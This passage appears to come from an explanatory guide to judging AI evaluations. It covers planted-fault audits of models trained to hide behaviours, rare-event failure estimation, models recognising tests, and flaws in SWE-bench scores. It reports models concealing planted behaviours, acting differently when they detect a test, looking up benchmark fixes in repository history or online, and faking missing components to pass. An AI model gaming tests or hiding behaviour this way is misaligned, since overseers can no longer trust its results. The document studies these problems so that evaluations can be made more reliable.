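A search may find no failures because the system is sound or because nobody searched hard enough. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, 8.6% of the items across all types of passage were confirmed failures. If each item independently had that chance of exposing a failure, a tester would have found none about 41% of the time after ten items and about 1% of the time after 50. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts therefore can't tell how severe a test was when it found no failures.

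What a search finds also depends on the searchers' skill and access. Nie and colleagues' writers could see how close each attempt had come to fooling the model, and without that feedback they might have needed many more tries. An automated search can also get stuck on unpromising prompts or vary the wrong part of the input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

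A report of a failed search should therefore state who searched, for how long, what they could see and change, and which failures they were looking for. Knowing that people spent 3,000 hours trying to break Anthropic's filter is much more informative than knowing only that nobody broke it. The later attempt that succeeded was against a different version, so it doesn't prove that the first search missed something. But it shows why even a large failed search shouldn't be taken as a guarantee.

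### Planting faults to test the search

Evaluators can measure how good a search is by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds. Sheshadri and colleagues obtained their success rates this way. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit to it.

The success rate shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind. If $\pi$ is the probability of a fault before the search and $s$ is the chance that the search would find it, the probability of a fault after a failed search is

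$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder's system has a fault like the planted ones. If a search with a success rate of 35.5% finds nothing, that chance falls only to 39%. With a success rate of 58%, it falls to 30%. Both results assume that the search never reports a fault in a sound system. AuditBench can't test that assumption, because every model in it has a planted fault.

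An average success rate can also hide large differences between faults. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from another auditing tool, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Two searches with similar averages can therefore be good at finding different faults, and someone who repeats only one search may keep missing the same kind.

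How a fault gets into a model also affects how easily it can be found. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

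The shop could run a small version of this test by secretly giving ten copies of the system one bad instruction each, such as "ignore the purchase date on orders over £200". If the clerks find eight of the ten faults, the Wilson interval for their success rate runs from 49% to 94%. The clerks might do worse on a fault that comes from the system's training rather than an instruction.

### From a failure to a failure rate

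When a clerk invents a request that the system gets wrong, somebody has to check how often customers send similar ones to estimate how common the failure is. Suppose the clerks find that the system often fails when a customer describes two purchases in one message, and the shop's records contain 200 such messages among 40,000, or 0.5%. A random sample of 400 requests would include about two of them.

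The staff can instead draw 100 requests at random from those 200 messages and 300 from all the others. Suppose the system fails on 40 of the 100 and none of the 300. Its failure rate in the sample is 10%, but the sample contains far too many two-purchase messages. To correct for this, the staff weight each failure by how common that kind of request is in use, compared with the sample:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

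Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails on request $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of drawing that request in real use, and $q$ is its probability in the sample. Two-purchase messages make up 0.5% of use and 25% of the sample, so each failure counts as $0.005/0.25 = 0.02$. The estimated failure rate is $40 \times 0.02/400$, or 0.2%. If that is the true rate, an ordinary random sample of 400 would show no failures about 45% of the time.

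This method, called importance sampling, gives a precise estimate of the failures the clerks already know about, but not of the rest. A request of any other kind has a weight of $0.995/0.75$, or about 1.33. A single failure among those 300 requests would have added 0.33 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, more than all 40 known failures combined. By the rule of three, requests of the other kinds could still fail up to 1% of the time.

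The same reweighting works for the many possible answers to one prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a failure is rare enough, direct sampling will almost certainly estimate its probability as zero. Developers can instead sample from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures. This is a more extreme form of the problem with the shop's other 300 requests.

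Another method, splitting, breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that scores how close each sample comes to failure, keeps the closest, makes new variations of them, and measures how many reach the next level. If one in ten samples gets through each of six levels, the failure has a probability of one in a million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but use more of the budget on partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

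### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried yet. They begin with the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which may be well above zero even if the model behaved properly when someone tried the prompt once. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

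$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then $-\log_{10} Q$ falls from 4 to 3 as $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, even though the behaviour might never have appeared in a test of 1,000 prompts.

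For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues report that when they used 900 prompts to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were this close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

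Most of the misuse tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. The forecasts also assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt breaks that assumption, so the forecasts can supplement a red team but can't replace it.

### When the system recognises the test

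A system might also respond to signs that somebody is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Some of this performance may reflect the writing style of whichever model took part in the real conversations, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in a separate experiment.

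A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or behave differently because of it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers.

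A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

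A good result is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour in use when the test is recognisable as a test, especially if the system would have a reason to act differently when tested. The shop can send test requests in the same format and through the same channel as real ones, and have clerks check a random sample of live decisions. If the system scores 95% in the test but the clerks find only 85% of its live decisions correct, it may have recognised the test, or customers may be sending harder requests.

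## Judging the SWE-bench scores step by step

Suppose the shop's manager also wants an AI agent to fix bugs in the shop's website. Suppliers quote high scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two coding benchmarks whose scores AI developers have widely reported when releasing models. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page with 97.0%. Would the model fix about 97 of every 100 bugs in the shop's website?

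The score means the model's changes passed the tests on 485 of 500 tasks. Whether it predicts anything about the shop's software depends on where the model got its fixes, what the tests check, and how closely the shop's code resembles the benchmark's.

### How a past repair becomes a test item

Open-source projects publish their code in a repository, which also records every change. On GitHub, a website that hosts many of these projects, users report bugs as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". The project's maintainers review each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the code.

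The creators of SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned resolved issues from 12 Python projects into test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how an item works:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.
2. It changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone.
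4. The grader also runs tests that the old code already passed, to check that the change has not broken anything else.
5. The model passes the item only if its code passes every test.

The tests for the bug come from the pull request that originally fixed it. The developers wrote them to check their own change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, so the tests can depend on decisions that aren't described in the issue.

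In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this fault. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025) describe it in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. In a sample from three of the projects, the original fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

### Fixes that models remembered

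The original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data. To test for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. Another model then checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that one fix had deleted from an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers of the change. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence, because the prompt described the behaviour to fix and a programmer who knew the project could have guessed much of the answer.

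OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated this share for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, without showing the code, and noted when a model supplied details it had not been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where a model named the right file, which it might do because it knows the project well. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled part of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain unless they had seen it before.

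To find out how much this familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
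| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most.

The disguise may also have made the tasks harder. In one example, the informative name `QuerySet` became the misleading `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But the disguise reduced the model's passes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and a similar loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five passes, which chance could easily hide.

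The shop's code is private, so an agent won't have the advantage of already knowing its file names or past fixes. The scores on disguised code are therefore a better guide for the manager, even if renaming made those tasks somewhat too hard.

### Tests that require unstated details

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

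OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the solution, as in the Pylint task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
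- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the rate of faulty tasks among the other 362 is unknown. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set.

These flaws lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers and give an advantage to models that have. Suppose a model that has never seen the Pylint fix has a 5% chance of choosing the right function name, while one that remembers the fix has an 80% chance. The second model is then 16 times as likely to pass. On a fair task, the two models might pass 70% and 90% of the time, which would make the second only 1.3 times as likely to pass. Passing the Pylint task is therefore better evidence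 that a model has seen the fix than that it can program well.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites. The parameter was not in the issue, but the model's written reasoning included a note that it had probably appeared around Django version 4.1. Memory may not explain all 31 passes, because a model can sometimes infer a likely name from the surrounding code.

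If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, unless Vals AI used corrected tests. The model may have remembered the details, guessed them well, or found some of these tasks easier than OpenAI's reviewers expected. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the rise from about 84% to 97% is poor evidence of better programming.

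In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark with "code that models have not yet seen". It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, many of which require changes to several files. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with strong copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected these licences to deter AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. Human writers added requirements to each task to supply details missing from the original issues.

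A licence may discourage training on the code, but the code is still online. OpenAI probed models for memorised answers to SWE-Bench Pro and found some, though they were much rarer and less detailed than for SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

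### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

Most of the flaws cause correct work to be rejected, so a 30% share of broken tasks doesn't mean the 80.3% score is 30 points too high. Tests that insist on one way of writing the code, missing requirements and misleading instructions all lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the fix. Only tests that check too little raise it, by accepting incomplete fixes. The human reviewers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents named them in 4.1%.

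The reviewers' figures give a rough range for the best model's true score. Its reported score of 80.3% means 587 passes and 144 failures. About 69 tasks had tests that checked too little. If the model passed all of those with incomplete fixes, only 518 of its passes were valid, and its true score was 71%. The other 180 broken tasks mostly have tests that reject correct fixes. If these account for all 144 failures, the true score could be as high as 100%. It is probably well inside this range, but the share of broken tasks isn't enough to work out where.

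The makers of SWE-Bench Pro replied in October with a revised version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. They sorted these 480 tasks by their main defect:

| Defect | Usual effect on an honest score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or test environment decides the result | Lowers it | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | Lowers it | 141 |
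| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers it | 15 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Raises it | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Raises it | 22 |
| Other changes | Unclear | 21 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. In 223 tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only the grading files, for example to run fewer unrelated tests. Many of those tasks may have worked well enough before.

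Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If an instruction left something out, they added it instead of changing the test to match. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix then had to solve the task from the new text. If the fault was in the tests, the engineers usually discarded the task.

One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", while the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". Every system that Dan and colleagues ran on the old version failed. After they added a sentence about removing ".app", all five systems they tried passed.

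On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four (99.4%), and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. This suggests that faulty tasks caused many of the earlier failures. But Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they tested, so some models may have remembered them.

### Fixes that agents looked up

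An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to find it during the test. The original SWE-Bench Pro environments contained each repository's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. An agent with web access could also find the fix on GitHub.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how this was discovered at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend of training, a model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough to top the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. Repository history left in the test environments had caused the increase. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about the same company's models, states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used let agents retrieve answers in some way.

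Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, also audited agents on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve found Claude models had passed some tasks by reading the fix in the repository's history. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, a Datacurve speaker said that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes this way in 25% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The figures are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the speaker did not give exact numbers of trials.

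In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. To measure how this affected scores, Jain then removed the repository history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again.

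| Model | Standard test (%) | Sealed test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |

The difference was under one point for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and generally small for GPT models. Cursor sells coding tools and has its own private benchmark, so it benefits if customers distrust public ones. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most points.

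A model may retrieve a fix it didn't need. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes used a retrieved fix, it used one on about 55% of all the tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points in the sealed test, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that one model, which had copied the published fix on 351 tasks, still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Part of the drop in scores may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

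SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test environments. Epoch AI also removes all history after the issue when it runs SWE-bench Verified, and it allows no network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history until grading and blocking GitHub's addresses.

With these precautions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, below the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported, but it reached 54.7% when CAIS used OpenAI's scaffold. These results give little sign that retrieved answers had inflated the reported scores of these two models. Both are older than Opus 4.8, and CAIS warns that more capable models may find ways around its precautions.

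A list of blocked addresses can leave other routes open, so SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent contact only the AI model that runs it. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software component made a fake one, which passed in their own environment. V2 therefore applies each agent's changes to a clean copy of the code before grading them. All the fakes that Dan and colleagues describe failed there.

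### What maintainers would merge

The project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified could reveal little about this because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches that had passed.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest from September 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that reviewers disagree or that standards change over time.

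METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, for example, its adjusted score is $0.34/0.68$, or 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, while the unadjusted gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for the variation in their decisions.

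The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 human fixes and has a Wilson interval of about 54% to 80%. A merge rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. This makes the size of the gap less certain than it looks, although the human fixes still did much better than the AI patches.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, and others for poor style or not following the project's conventions. For a while at least, the shop might accept a badly written patch that works, but not one that breaks the checkout page.

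METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and try again. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems, and newer models might do better. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR also found that scores improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's, but considers this evidence weak because the result depends on which models are included.

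METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on how often the tests are faulty. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one issue. But the maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, which is a stricter standard than whether it works. OpenAI found faulty tests in more than half of the tasks it audited, but it chose tasks that a strong model kept failing.

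### Private and fresh tasks

The private part of SWE-Bench Pro helps show whether models score well by remembering solutions or finding them online, because the startups' code isn't public. *SWE-Bench Pro*, its makers' summary for the ICML conference, reports that when the benchmark was new, the best models solved fewer than 45% of the public problems and fewer than 20% of the private ones. By September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's rankings, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to Morph, a company that tracks these scores.

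The rise from under 20% to 51.5% is good evidence that models have become better at repairing software, since they could not have found these fixes on the web. Changes in the scaffold may explain some of the rise. With 276 tasks, the margin of error on the private score is about six points. The ten-point gap between public and private tasks is weaker evidence of contamination, because the private tasks may be harder.

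Morph also lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, taken from a collection of developers' own reports. A supplier could quote any of the three figures as the best result on SWE-Bench Pro. Before comparing two scores, the manager should ask which set of tasks, scaffold and precautions were used for each.

SWE-rebench regularly collects new issues from GitHub to avoid testing models on old fixes. AI-Radar reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in a round from January 2026. AI Productivity reported that it solved 65.3% in the next round, which used issues from January and February. The model was the same, but the tasks were partly different and the organisers had removed a limit of 80 steps. SWE-rebench scores are therefore most useful for comparing models within one round.

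The best models scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, well above either result. Memorization may explain some of this difference, but the new tasks may also be harder.

### Benchmarks built to replace them

Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE avoids published fixes in another way. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. The solutions were never added to the projects, so an agent can't find them in the code's later history, and agents have no internet access. A hand-written grader checks what the program does instead of how the model wrote it. Rajan's audit found few wrong solutions among those that passed, though an AI attacker could still get some wrong ones past the grader.

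The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites METR's findings as one reason for this approach. Kimi K2.6, which Cognition calls the best open-source model at the time, scored between 3.8% and 37% on the first version, depending on the subset.

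Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had solved 99.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Some of this difference probably comes from FrontierCode's stricter grading and some from its harder tasks, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

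Datacurve and Cognition both have a commercial interest in showing that the older benchmarks are inadequate. Their own benchmarks are also recent, and OpenAI did not report many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified until about 18 months after helping to create it.

### Which claims survive

None of these scores directly measures how an agent would do on the shop's software. The manager could get closer by taking 50 bugs that her developers have already fixed, hiding the later history, and asking a developer to review the agent's patches. The published evidence still supports some narrower claims:

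| Check | Finding | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Models from three companies reproduced some fixes, and disguising the code lowered scores by 6 to 14 points (OpenAI; Chen and colleagues) | Models can fix many of these bugs even in disguised code |
| Tests in SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 138 often-failed tasks had serious flaws (OpenAI) | Models can fix many simple bugs in well-known Python projects, but gains above about 84% add little evidence |
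| Tests in SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of tasks were broken, with errors in both directions (OpenAI) | Models improved, but 80.3% is not a reliable measure of how many tasks they could solve |
| Repaired tasks | The best system solved 99.4% (Dan and colleagues) | Leading systems can meet nearly all of these requirements when the instructions state them, though memory may help |
| Answers within reach | Sealing the test lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% (Jain) | The model could solve most of the tasks without looking up the fix |
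| Maintainers' review | Adjusted scores were 24 points lower than benchmark scores (METR) | Many patches from 2024 and 2025 models were good enough to merge, but far fewer than passed the tests |
| Private code | The best score rose from under 20% to 51.5% (*SWE-Bench Pro*; Morph) | Models have become much better at passing repair tasks whose fixes were never public |
| Fresh tasks | Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% and 65.3% in successive rounds (AI-Radar; AI Productivity) | Models can fix many recent bugs, but the rate depends heavily on the tasks and rules |
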